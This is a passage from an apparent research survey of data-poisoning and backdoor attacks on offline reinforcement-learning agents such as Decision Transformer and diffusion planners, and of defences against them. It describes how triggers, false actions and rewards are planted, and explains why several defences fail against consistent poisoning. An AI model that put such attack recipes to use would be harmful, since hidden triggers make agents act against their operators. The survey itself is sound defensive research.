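|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, implicit Q-learning | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
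| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, implicit Q-learning | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The targeted attack did more harm than random reversal in five of the six cases. An older attack adapted from online learning was stronger in at least one case, cutting HalfCheetah's replay score to 1.7.

On Walker2d's medium data, CQL kept most of its score even with every reward reversed. All of that data comes from one partly trained agent, so a method that stays close to the data has little bad behaviour to choose from. On replay data, which includes the agent's early failures, reversing every reward reduced CQL's score to about zero.

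Xu and colleagues tested five value-based methods, but no sequence models or diffusion planners. The attack would probably work on Decision Transformer too. It consistently lowers the reward for actions that resemble good behaviour and raises it for actions that resemble bad behaviour, so it could reverse the order of the return labels, whereas scattered errors leave that order mostly intact.

### Sequence-level coverage

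Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for weak points in rare sequences of behaviour. They start from an established measure of how well a dataset covers what a policy does, the concentrability coefficient:

$$C = \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy $\pi$ visits a state and takes an action there, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the data. The coefficient is the largest such ratio, so a high value means that the policy depends on something the data rarely shows. Their extension applies the same ratio to a whole sequence $\tau$ of $l$ timesteps. The environment's own probabilities cancel, which leaves

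$$C_\tau = \sup_\tau \left[\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\beta(a_1 \mid s_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{\pi(a_l \mid s_l)}{\beta(a_l \mid s_l)}\right] \le C^l$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy, provided that each factor is at most $C$. Suppose the learned policy takes an action 90% of the time where the behaviour policy took it 30% of the time. The ratio is 3 for one step and $3^5 = 243$ for five such steps in a row. A manoeuvre can therefore be very rare in the data even though each of its steps is fairly common. Zhou and colleagues put this coefficient into a bound on the error in Q-values over the sequence:

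$$\text{error} \le \frac{2 R_{\max}\, C^l}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\epsilon$ is the error on the training data.

This bound allows the error to grow exponentially with sequence length, but doesn't show that the error actually does so. Adding up single-step bounds would give a bound that grows only linearly. The step to $C^l$ is also loose, because $C$ limits how often state-action pairs occur, not the ratio of action probabilities in each state. The bound doesn't apply directly to Decision Transformer, which has no Q-values, but Decision Transformer has a similar weakness because it needs examples of whole trajectories that reach the requested return.

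The attack groups similar state-action pairs, finds the rarest short patterns, and slightly changes their states and actions until they resemble common patterns. It changed 1% of the data, altering each number by at most 5% of the largest entry in the same state or action. Across four tasks, the average return fell by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker used features from a trained agent to group the data. CQL's return on Walker2d dropped from 3,132 to 438. An attacker with access to only 1% of that dataset reduced the return by 70%.

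The tests covered CQL, behaviour cloning and three other methods, but no sequence model or diffusion planner. The evidence that sequences matter is modest. Altering five consecutive timesteps cut the return by 85%, compared with 83% for five scattered ones. A version of CQL that learns from five steps at once lost 91% of its return, while the ordinary version lost 86%. Each comparison used a single random seed.

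The results for behaviour cloning are hard to explain. Its return fell by between 86% and 89% on the three robots, yet even if the attack had altered every example of some posture, it would have shifted the cloned torque by only about 5%. In the corruption benchmark, much larger changes to 30% of the actions reduced cloning's score by about a third. The clean result on Hopper is also odd, because the clone scored 3,450 after training on what the paper calls medium-level data, and a medium agent reaches only about a third of an expert's score. Other researchers should repeat this experiment before anyone treats 1% as enough to disable an offline agent.

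### Indirect evidence on Decision Diffuser

None of these studies trained a diffusion planner on corrupted data. The closest test is the cube-pushing experiment by Ajay and colleagues, in which some actions were random. But the gripper carried out those actions, so the records were accurate, and the randomness also affected the robot at run time.

Liu and colleagues used diffusion models to find and repair corrupted data, and they report that even a little noise in the training set can make an ordinary diffusion model overfit to the altered points. A model trained in the usual way detected corrupted entries at first but soon began to fit the corruption as well, so they had to change the training loss. Decision Diffuser's planner uses the ordinary loss and learns to generate states, so it could learn from false states to plan sudden jumps that no torque can produce.

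## Experiments with backdoors: hidden behaviour learned from data

A backdoored agent behaves badly only when the trigger is present, so backdoor experiments test each agent with and without the trigger.

Dai and colleagues distinguish two goals for a backdoor. A policy-level backdoor makes the agent do its task badly, by whatever actions, and researchers measure it by the drop in return. An action-level backdoor forces one chosen action, such as a sharp left turn, and researchers measure how often the agent outputs that action. An action-level attack can fully succeed with little change in return, for example when a robot makes one forced movement and then recovers.

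An attacker can plant either kind of backdoor by poisoning the dataset before training or by modifying a trained model. Modifying a model takes much less data, but the attacker needs access to the model.

### Lowering the return by poisoning the dataset

BAFFLE, by Gong and colleagues, is a policy-level attack that changes only the dataset. They first trained an agent on the original data to earn as little reward as possible. They then altered a random 10% of the transitions by adding the trigger to the state, replacing the action with the one this agent would take, and replacing the reward with one higher than 75% of the rewards in the data. They avoided the highest rewards because a large number of those would look suspicious.

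The high reward matters for algorithms that learn values, which might otherwise learn to avoid the false action. An attack on behaviour cloning needs only the false action, since that is the training target. Few or no states in the clean data look like those containing the trigger, so there are few or no correct examples to counteract the false actions.

Gong and colleagues trained nine offline algorithms on poisoned data for Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a simulated driving task. Without the trigger, the agents performed 3.4% worse on average than agents trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared for 20 timesteps in a row, their performance fell by about half or more. The same trigger had little effect on agents trained on clean data, so the poisoned data caused most of the drop.

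None of the nine algorithms was a return-conditioned sequence model. Behaviour cloning is the closest, since it also learns by predicting recorded actions.

| Task | Average drop, nine algorithms | Cloning's return, no trigger | Cloning's return, with trigger | Cloning's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 63.2% | 3,544 | 699 | 86.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 53.9% | 4,174 | 2,296 | 41.3% |
| Walker2d | 64.7% | 835 | 303 | 76.2% |
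| Driving | 47.4% | 400 | 207 | 35.5% |

The drops are measured on a scale where 0 is the return of the worst agent that Gong and colleagues trained, so a drop of 100% would mean doing as badly as an agent trained to fail. Cloning lost 60% on average, compared with 49.5% for CQL, so learning without value estimates gave no protection here.

The driving average is misleading because most of the agents could hardly drive even without the trigger. Only three of the nine earned 400 points or more, and the other six earned 221 or less. With the trigger, the three competent agents lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1% of their points, an average of 27%.

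Consecutive triggers usually did much more damage than spread-out ones. On Hopper, 20 consecutive triggered timesteps lowered performance by 63.2%, while one triggered timestep in every 50, which also adds up to 20 in a full episode, lowered it by 28.3%. On HalfCheetah, the drops were 53.9% and 12.9%. A robot can probably recover more easily from one bad action than from twenty in a row. The Hopper clone was an exception, losing 62.5% of its performance even when the triggers were spread out.

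### The same attack on sequence models

Dai and colleagues tried an action-level version of BAFFLE on Decision Transformer, Graph Decision Transformer and Decision ConvFormer. They used six D4RL tasks: the three robots, an ant maze, the kitchen, and a simulated hand that turns a pen. Their poisoned data contained a chosen target action instead of a bad agent's actions. They also poisoned entire trajectories, 10% of the total, whereas Gong and colleagues had poisoned 10% of transitions, scattered at random.

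Their main measure is the attack success rate. In each of 100 episodes, the trigger appears at a single timestep. The attack succeeds if every number $\hat a_j$ in the model's action is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding number in the target action $a^\dagger$:

$$|\hat a_j - a^\dagger_j| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } j$$

The attack fails on Hopper unless all three torques match the target. Success is much harder on the simulated hand, where 24 numbers must match. Benign performance is the backdoored model's return without the trigger, divided by the clean model's return and capped at 100%.

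BAFFLE succeeded 36.9% of the time on average across all models, tasks and targets, with a benign performance of 79.2%. The correct success rate is probably nearer 33%. The paper prints the same three Decision Transformer results in two places, with attack success and benign performance swapped. The version in the table below is more plausible, because success generally rises and benign performance generally falls as the amount of poison increases. The paper also lists identical scores for BAFFLE and another attack in three tests on Decision ConvFormer, which looks like a copying error.

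| Share of trajectories poisoned | Hopper: success / benign | HalfCheetah: success / benign | Walker2d: success / benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.3% / 98.6% | 9.3% / 93.0% | 0.0% / 98.3% |
| 50% | 96.0% / 97.2% | 22.7% / 94.5% | 3.0% / 93.3% |
| 90% | 100% / 84.8% | 17.7% / 89.2% | 100% / 6.4% |

In these tests, the target action set every number to its maximum. On Walker2d, the attack worked reliably only when 90% of the trajectories were poisoned, and at that rate the model could barely walk.

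One likely reason for the poor results is a mismatch between training and testing. Every state in a poisoned trajectory contains the trigger, so the model usually learns the target action in a context full of triggered states and earlier target actions, whereas in the test a single triggered state follows a normal history. Dai and colleagues identify this mismatch, and one of their experiments supports the explanation. When they put the trigger in every state of the context while training their own attack, its success rate fell from 71.9% to 52.8%.

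The low average may be due more to this version of the attack than to the models, so it doesn't show that sequence models resist poisoned datasets. In a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Dai and colleagues again altered 10% of the trajectories but used a different trigger, and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time for the same extreme target.

Dai and colleagues also measured how a BAFFLE backdoor affected the return. The backdoored model earned 75% of a clean model's return without the trigger, and between 48% and 62% with various patterns of repeated triggers. The triggers did reduce the return, but a developer would probably notice the 25% loss that was present even without them.

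### TrojanTO: modifying a trained model

Dai and colleagues designed the TrojanTO attack for these models. It takes a model that someone else has trained and continues training it on a few trajectories, some of them altered. Its average success rate was 71.9%, with a benign performance of 91.4%.

The paper compares TrojanTO's attack budget of 0.3% of trajectories with BAFFLE's 10%, but the two figures measure different things. TrojanTO's figure is the ten trajectories it used for extra training, divided by the average of 3,318 in the six datasets. The attacker neither alters nor needs access to the data that originally trained the victim's model. Poisoned examples are common in the extra training, since each clean batch has a copy containing a triggered state. The result shows how little data an attacker needs once they can change the model's weights, but not that poisoning 0.3% of a public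 dataset would produce a backdoor.

The attack has three main parts. It uses only long trajectories, on the assumption that these show successful behaviour. It puts the trigger at a single timestep of each altered batch, which makes training resemble the later test. It alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model, so that each better suits the other. Without this alternation, the success rate fell to 50.7%. Leaving out the selection of long trajectories mainly harmed normal behaviour, lowering benign performance to 85.0%.

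The table shows TrojanTO's success rate by task, averaged over three target actions.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 36.2% | 50.8% | 93.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Walker2d | 99.0% | 41.8% | 99.5% |
| Ant maze | 29.6% | 33.4% | 57.2% |
| Kitchen | 96.9% | 88.9% | 96.0% |
| Pen | 66.1% | 66.7% | 42.8% |
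| Average | 71.3% | 63.1% | 81.4% |

Graph Decision Transformer has the lowest average attack success rate, mostly because of Walker2d. This is weak evidence that its graph offers protection, since the attack succeeded almost every time on HalfCheetah. A backdoor with a high success rate can still be noticeable. In the kitchen environment, Decision Transformer's benign performance fell to 45.5%, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem.

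Success also depended heavily on the target action.

| Target action | BAFFLE | TrojanTO |
|---|---|---|
| Every number at its maximum | 86.2% (about 74% after correcting the swap) | 97.9% |
| A rising sequence of numbers | 11.2% | 55.0% |
| A fixed set of random numbers | about 13% | about 63% |

Extreme actions are probably easier targets because the model's output has a limit. A strong push in the right direction reaches the maximum, whereas an intermediate torque has to be neither too high nor too low. A study that tested only the extreme target would make both attacks look much stronger.

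The rising sequence was sometimes an impossible target. It begins 0, 0.1, 0.2, so if it continues in equal steps over the hand's 24 numbers, it ends at 2.3, but the hand accepts values only up to 1. Every attack on every model scored 0% in that test, but these scores don't measure the models' resistance to backdoors.

The attack's success rate also depended on which numbers in the state carried the trigger, ranging from 0% to 91.5% on HalfCheetah. Dai and colleagues tried to predict the best choice from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, but this worked no better than choosing at random. On Hopper, using 1,000 trajectories instead of ten raised benign performance from 87% to 100% but left the attack's success rate at about 60%.

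An attacker in the real world might not be able to reproduce a trigger exactly. When Dai and colleagues varied the trigger's values by up to 10%, the success rate stayed at 100% on HalfCheetah and fell from 98.0% to 77.7% on Walker2d. The backdoor therefore responds to a range of inputs similar to the trigger, which makes it easier to activate but also more likely to be triggered by accident.

### Rewards and the length of the context

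Most earlier backdoor attacks in reinforcement learning rely on rewards, but rewards matter little here because the false action is already a training target. When Dai and colleagues changed the rewards that accompany the target action on Hopper and Walker2d, neither attack success nor benign performance changed much. They did not test an attack that leaves every action unchanged and gives bad episodes high rewards.

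A trigger affects these models for longer than it affects an ordinary policy, because it stays in their context. A behaviour-cloning agent that receives only the current state returns to normal as soon as the trigger is gone, unless its body is already in a position that is hard to recover from. Decision Transformer still has the triggered state in its input for the next 19 decisions. Dai and colleagues used this to train backdoors that repeat the target action for 5, 10 or 15 timesteps after a single trigger. They scored the backdoors by the harmonic mean of attack success and benign performance, which is high only if both are high. Scores on the three robots were between 85% and 97%.

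The context length also limits how long the backdoor's effect can last. With a context length of 20, the triggered state leaves the input after 20 timesteps and the backdoor switches off. An attacker who wants a longer effect has to show the trigger again. In tests of return, a trigger that lasted 5 timesteps left TrojanTO's model with 77% of a clean model's return, but one that lasted 10 left it with 2%.

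### A driving agent based on Decision Transformer

In most of these experiments, the attacker has to change the numbers that reach the agent. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead used a trigger that could occur on a real road, such as two cars passing the agent's car at the same moment, one on each side. They poisoned 10% of the training data in a driving simulator so that the agent would turn sharply or brake when it detected the manoeuvre.

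One of the attacked agents was CDT, a version of Decision Transformer that takes both a safety target and a target return. The experiment is therefore one of the few direct tests of a poisoned dataset on a return-conditioned sequence model. The table shows how often the backdoored agents failed to reach their destination, with and without the trigger. COptiDICE is a different type of offline algorithm, also designed to respect safety limits.

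| Roads | CDT, no trigger | CDT, with trigger | COptiDICE, no trigger | COptiDICE, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15% | 73% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium | 32% | 69% | 15% | 100% |
| Hard | 34% | 65% | 33% | 100% |

CDT was vulnerable, but less so than COptiDICE. The trigger lowered CDT's return by 35% to 51%, and COptiDICE's by 69% to 98%. Chen, Feng and colleagues suspect that CDT's random choice of actions sometimes let it avoid the dangerous one. This is a guess, because CDT also differs from COptiDICE in its network, loss and use of extra training data.

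Their first agents also reacted to manoeuvres that only resembled the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two. On the medium and hard roads, these similar manoeuvres caused failures in 78% to 100% of episodes. Adding examples of correct driving in response to them reduced the failure rate to between 9% and 13%. Without such examples, ordinary traffic can set off a backdoor that has a complicated trigger, and so reveal it.

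### Fewer examples, and a backdoor that appears after deletion

Other recent attacks target algorithms that learn values. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 5% of transitions instead of 10%, choosing those with the largest temporal-difference errors because these most influence the value estimates. When the trigger appeared every ten timesteps on Walker2d, CQL's return fell from 3,430 to 452. Poisoning randomly chosen transitions left it at 2,972.

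The attack was much weaker under other conditions. With a trigger every 20 timesteps, CQL still earned 3,166 on Walker2d, and showing the trigger for 20 timesteps in a row lowered its HalfCheetah return by only 8%. There is little reason to expect this way of choosing transitions to work as well on Decision Transformer, which has no value estimates to influence.

Zhao and colleagues also tested BAFFLE, and their results cast doubt on how well it stays hidden. When CQL was trained on Hopper's medium data poisoned by BAFFLE, it earned only 951 without any trigger, compared with the normal return of about 2,000 that they give. So the average loss of 3.4% that Gong and colleagues reported doesn't hold for every dataset.

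*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays mostly inactive until someone deletes data. The attacker contributes two groups of trajectories with the same trigger and equally high rewards. One group pairs the trigger with bad actions and the other with good ones, so the two largely cancel out in training. Later the attacker asks the data's owner to delete the good group, for example under a privacy law. Once the owner removes that group's influence from the model, the bad group dominates.

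The cancellation is not always complete. In one test of implicit Q-learning on Hopper, the trigger already lowered the return by 26% before any deletion. The attack also requires the owner to delete one batch from a contributor and keep another. Given equal numbers of good and bad examples, a Decision Transformer trained with squared error would output the average of the two actions, so hiding the backdoor well would probably take more good examples than bad ones.

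### Real robot arms

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial robot arms, using ordinary workshop objects in the camera's view as triggers. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set, to make the arm drop a part while lifting it.

Over two tasks on each arm, the backdoored policies succeeded in 37 of 40 runs without the trigger and dropped the part as intended in 36 of 40 runs with it. The policy was an imitation learner with no return label, so the study doesn't test return conditioning, but it does show that a few altered demonstrations can be enough to plant a backdoor when the dataset is small. The triggered movement was also physically ordinary, so limits on the arm's speed or force would not have stopped it.

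### Diffusion planners

No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in Diffuser, Decision Diffuser or any other return-conditioned diffusion planner. The nearest evidence comes from image generators. *TrojanWorld* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that use a learned world model, lists BadDiffusion among the early attacks on generative models. BadDiffusion alters an image diffusion model's training so that the model produces normal pictures from ordinary noise but the attacker's chosen picture when the starting noise contains a trigger. A diffusion model can therefore learn a hidden response without losing its normal abilities.

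How far this carries over to Decision Diffuser is uncertain. BadDiffusion alters the noise process used in training, which an attacker who can only edit the dataset cannot do. Its trigger is also in the starting noise, which the user's own program generates in Decision Diffuser. An attacker who can influence only the robot's surroundings or sensors would have to put the trigger in the observed states.

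*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) also warns that attacking a diffusion policy differs from attacking a text-to-image model. It studies imitation policies that generate actions from camera images and finds that small changes to those images at run time can mislead the policies. It attributes part of this weakness to the network that processes the images. Decision Diffuser has no such network in the D4RL robot tasks because it receives the state as a short list of numbers.

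The design of Decision Diffuser suggests that dataset poisoning could still work through the inverse dynamics model. BAFFLE changes the state and action in a transition, but the recorded next state still reflects the robot's real movement. The inverse dynamics model would therefore learn to output the bad action when the current state contains the trigger and the next state is the one that the good action led to. When the trigger appeared at run time, the model would output the bad action even if the planner had generated a sensible next state. The return label would not prevent this, because the inverse dynamics model does not receive it.

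The planner would also learn from the altered states. If a tenth of the states in its training data contain the trigger, some of its generated plans should contain it too, even when the robot's observations do not. Someone who inspected such plans might discover the backdoor.

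## Defences: robust training, detection, certificates and removal

A defender can try to limit the damage during training, look for signs of tampering in the data or the model, or remove the effect of bad data afterwards. Most of these defences need some advance knowledge, such as which trajectories are trustworthy or which part of the data is corrupted.

### Training that discounts surprising data

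*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* presents a corruption benchmark and Robust Decision Transformer, which makes three changes to the original model.

The first change makes the network less dependent on any single input feature. During training, it sets a random share $p$ of the numbers in each token's vector $h$, called an embedding, to zero:

$$\tilde h = M(p) \odot h$$

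$M(p)$ is a random mask of zeros and ones. If $p$ is 0.1 and the embedding has 128 numbers, about 13 of them are set to zero each time. Masking individual numbers worked better than deleting whole states. The researchers attribute this to corrupted trajectories having less redundant information to fill the gaps. A $p$ of 0.1 helped, but 0.5 or more could hurt performance.

The second change reduces the influence of examples that the model predicts badly. The model learns to predict rewards as well as actions, and each prediction gets a weight that shrinks as its error $\delta$ grows:

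$$w = e^{-\beta\delta^2}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(w^a_t\,(\delta^a_t)^2 + w^r_t\,(\delta^r_t)^2\right)$$

The superscripts mark actions and rewards, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the error grows. With $\beta = 1$, the setting for the robots, an error of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.99 and an error of 2 gets 0.02. The program treats the weights as constants when it updates the network. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making large errors larger.

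The third change edits the dataset. Halfway through training, the program starts to compare each prediction error with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all such errors:

$$z = \frac{\delta - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If $z$ exceeds a threshold, the program permanently replaces the recorded action or reward with the model's prediction. After replacing a reward, it recalculates the returns-to-go. It does not correct states, because trying to do so lowered performance. A kitchen state has 60 numbers and an action only nine, so states are much harder to predict.

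The table shows average scores on the benchmark's nine small datasets, with 30% of the states, actions or rewards altered.

| Altered element | Decision Transformer, random | Robust version, random | Decision Transformer, adversarial | Robust version, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 46.0 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | 38.5 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Rewards | 50.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
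| Average | 45.1 | 57.8 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

The score doubled under adversarial changes to the actions, where Decision Transformer had been weakest. Training took only about 5% longer. Under random corruption on the three robots, the gain shrank from 6.8 points with a tenth of the episodes to 4.4 points with all of them. With all the episodes, Robust IQL still scored slightly higher when actions or rewards were altered.

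In ablations on three datasets, each change helped on its own, but none matched the full method. The error-based weights usually helped most. They did less for plain behaviour cloning, raising its average under random corruption from 31.1 to 33.7. Without the other changes, predicting rewards helped when states or actions were corrupted but hurt when rewards were corrupted.

The researchers got these results knowing which element of the data was corrupted, which someone who downloads a suspicious dataset normally wouldn't know. They switched on action replacement only in tests with corrupted actions, and reward replacement only in tests with corrupted rewards. They also chose some other settings according to which element they had corrupted.

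### When bad data is easy to predict

Robust Decision Transformer relies on the assumption that false actions and rewards cause larger prediction errors than genuine ones. This assumption held well in the benchmark, where 80% to 90% of the actions it flagged were corrupted by halfway through training. But the benchmark's false actions are scattered through the data, and an attacker can make false actions consistent.

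In the earlier example, 100 clean trajectories choose +1 and 50 false ones choose −1, all with the same state and return. Ordinary training predicts 0.33. With $\beta = 1$, the defence then gives each clean action a weight of 0.64 and each false one 0.17, which raises the weighted average to 0.77. Repeating the calculation raises it to about 0.98, so the defence removes almost all of the false trajectories' effect here.

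If there are only 10 clean trajectories, ordinary training predicts −0.67. The clean actions then have the larger errors, so the defence gives them smaller weights and makes the poisoning worse, moving the prediction to about −0.99. Weighting by error favours whichever action is more common in a given situation, and at a high requested return that can be the false one.

The $z$-score has a related weakness, because the bad data also raises the mean and standard deviation used to calculate it. Suppose a share $q$ of the actions all have the same large error and the rest have almost none. The $z$-score of the bad actions is then $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is about 10 when 1% of the actions are bad, 3 when 10% are bad and 1.5 when 30% are bad. A fixed threshold of 5 would catch the bad actions only in the 1% case.

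A backdoor is likely to defeat both mechanisms. Its false actions come with a trigger that clean data rarely or never contains, so the network can learn to predict them accurately without getting worse on clean data. Their errors are then small and their weights are close to 1. Because the replacement starts halfway through training, the network has time to learn the false actions first. The researchers did not test Robust Decision Transformer against backdoors.

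### Comparing the data with trusted examples

A defender who has some trusted trajectories can look for data that resembles them, however easy or hard it is to predict. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to tell trusted trajectories from those in the main dataset. For each trajectory $\tau$ in the main dataset, the classifier outputs a probability $d(\tau)$ that it came from the trusted set, which gives the weight

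$$w(\tau) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)},\; 0.001,\; 2\right)$$

A trajectory with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.11. At 0.9 the ratio would be 9, but the upper limit reduces it to 2. The program then trains an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy on the main dataset with these weights. The ratio estimates how much more common a trajectory is in clean data than in the main dataset. With a perfect classifier and no limits, the weighted loss would therefore equal the loss on clean data on average.

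Pandian and Baheri prove an error bound that does not depend on the share of bad trajectories, provided the limits are wide enough. The bound still includes a term for the classifier's mistakes. If a share $\alpha$ of the trajectories is bad, the upper limit must be at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, so a limit of 2 covers contamination of up to 50%.

Their experiments go well beyond that range. Weighted cloning kept more than 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted. When every HalfCheetah trajectory had noisy actions, it still earned more than 10,000 points, compared with about 2,500 for plain cloning. This result is hard to explain, because there were no clean trajectories to favour. The score is also high for a dataset the paper calls "medium", since a Decision Transformer trained on clean medium data earned only about 5,000 in the TrojanTO experiments. The trusted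 set was also large, at 20% of the expert trajectories.

The method gives one weight to a whole trajectory, which suits defence against attacks that add complete false episodes. BAFFLE alters a random 10% of transitions, so practically every 1,000-step episode would contain some, and lowering the weight of every affected trajectory would mean discarding nearly the whole dataset. Good behaviour that is missing from the trusted set would also lose weight. Pandian and Baheri did not test backdoors or sequence models, although the same weights could multiply Decision Transformer's loss.

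ADG, the diffusion-based method from the corruption experiments, tries to repair bad entries without discarding them. Like Robust Decision Transformer, its diffusion model can learn to reproduce the corruption. Consistent false data would presumably be harder to separate from clean data than noise would. DMBP, another diffusion-based method, is meant for disturbed state observations at run time and does not clean the training set.

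### Finding altered data and backdoors

The simplest check for tampering is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish the hash so that users can check their downloads. This detects altered copies, but it does not help if the original publisher poisoned the data.

Gong and colleagues also tested two methods for detecting poisoned examples from a trained network's internal activity. Activation clustering sorts the inputs into two groups by the activity they produce and flags the smaller group if it contains less than 35% of the inputs. The spectral method flags the inputs whose activity is most unusual, but the defender must set how many to flag. Gong and colleagues set this to 1.2 times the true number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

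They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method flags). Averaged over both methods and nine algorithms, the score was 0.12 on Hopper, 0.07 on HalfCheetah, 0.21 on Walker2d and 0.34 on the driving task. If a tenth of the examples were poisoned, as in the training data, flagging every example would score 0.18, which is higher than the detectors' average on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

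Some individual results were better than the averages. In the driving task, activation clustering identified the poisoned images perfectly for CQL and scored 0.94 for implicit Q-learning, but 0 for three other algorithms. The white square used as a trigger differs sharply from the pixels around it, which may make it easier to detect than a changed joint reading.

Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents. Gong and colleagues point out that BAFFLE is difficult for Neural Cleanse because the trigger does not lead to one particular output.

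TrojanTO reports similar tests on a backdoored Decision Transformer. Activation clustering found nothing. The paper suggests that returns, states and actions produce such different activity in the network that the small effect of a trigger gets lost. The supporting plot compares clean and backdoored models on clean trajectories, where a well-hidden backdoor should make little difference, so it doesn't confirm this explanation. At one threshold on HalfCheetah, the spectral method flagged all the triggered inputs and only 3% of the clean ones. On Hopper and Walker2d, it flagged almost no triggered inputs at any threshold.

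### Repairing a backdoored model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little longer on other data. Developers often do this for other reasons, and the two main studies disagree about whether it also removes backdoors.

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their BAFFLE agents on the clean transitions that the poisoned ones had replaced, for a tenth of the original training time. They then showed the agents the trigger every 20 timesteps. Performance under the trigger changed by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on HalfCheetah, −0.9% on Walker2d and 1.2% in the driving task. If these percentages refer to the return, fine-tuning recovered about a quarter of the return lost to the trigger on HalfCheetah and about a twentieth on Hopper.

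Fine-tuning was the best defence tested against TrojanTO. Fine-tuning a backdoored HalfCheetah model on ten clean trajectories, for a tenth of the original training steps, reduced the attack success rate from 100% to about 4%, while normal performance stayed above 90%.

The way the attackers planted the backdoors may explain the difference. BAFFLE's false examples are present throughout training, whereas TrojanTO adds its backdoor to a finished model with a short period of extra training, which further training may undo more easily. The length of the fine-tuning cannot explain the difference, since it was the same share of training in both studies. The amount of clean data cannot explain it either, since the BAFFLE agents had far more of it.

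The studies also measured different things. In the TrojanTO tests, a small shift in one of HalfCheetah's six torques makes an attack count as a failure, even if the robot still lurches. Those tests did show that the fine-tuned model's action stayed near the target. The BAFFLE tests measured the return, which a small change in a bad action may barely improve. Clean data contains no examples of the trigger, so fine-tuning on it doesn't directly teach the model the right response to the trigger. Any improvement must be a side effect of other changes to the weights.

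None of the BAFFLE agents was a Decision Transformer, and the TrojanTO result comes from one robot and one target action. Developers therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model trained on a poisoned dataset.

Both studies also tested a defence that strips triggers from incoming states. It learns the main directions in which clean states vary and discards the rest of each state. With BAFFLE's trigger present, it raised the cloned Hopper agent's return from 911 to 1,502 but lowered the HalfCheetah clone's from 3,168 to 2,964. It stopped TrojanTO in most settings but left the robots with at most 16% of their normal performance. In the TrojanTO tests it kept only five to ten directions, while HalfCheetah and Walker2d states have 17 numbers, so it probably discarded information the robots needed.

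Deleting neurons worked no better. Removing the 20% that responded most to the trigger left TrojanTO with a 33% success rate and the robots with 38% of their normal performance. This defence also requires the defender to already have the trigger.

### What a certificate guarantees

The tests above show only how a defence performs against particular attacks, whereas a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a certificate from differential privacy, a technique developed to protect individual records. Their method adds random noise to the training updates so that no small group of records can greatly affect the result.

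Let $D$ be a clean dataset, $\tilde D$ a version with up to $r$ altered trajectories or transitions, and $M$ the training procedure. Differential privacy ensures that for any set $S$ of possible policies,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(\tilde D) \in S] + \delta$$

so a policy that is likely after clean training can't become very unlikely after poisoned training. The expected return $J$ then has a lower limit:

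$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\left(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\right)$$

Here $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the policies trained on the clean and poisoned data, and $b$ is the highest possible return. If the clean policy earns 16, $\epsilon$ is 0.69 and $\delta$ is negligible, the poisoned policy earns at least 8 on average. Altering more data increases $\epsilon$ and so weakens the guarantee.

Another certificate covers single decisions. The program trains 50 policies with different random noise and takes a vote on the action. If the winning action is far enough ahead, no attack of size $r$ can change the result.

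In the Atari game Freeway, performance falls by no more than half with up to 7% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA, an earlier certified defence. In Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. The comparison is doubtful because 0.008% of the Freeway dataset's 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. COPA can also guarantee returns only for shortened games, because it has to search through all possible courses of play.

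The certificates for single decisions allow a fairer comparison. The table shows results for DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm. The last column gives the average number of trajectories an attacker could alter without changing the chosen action.

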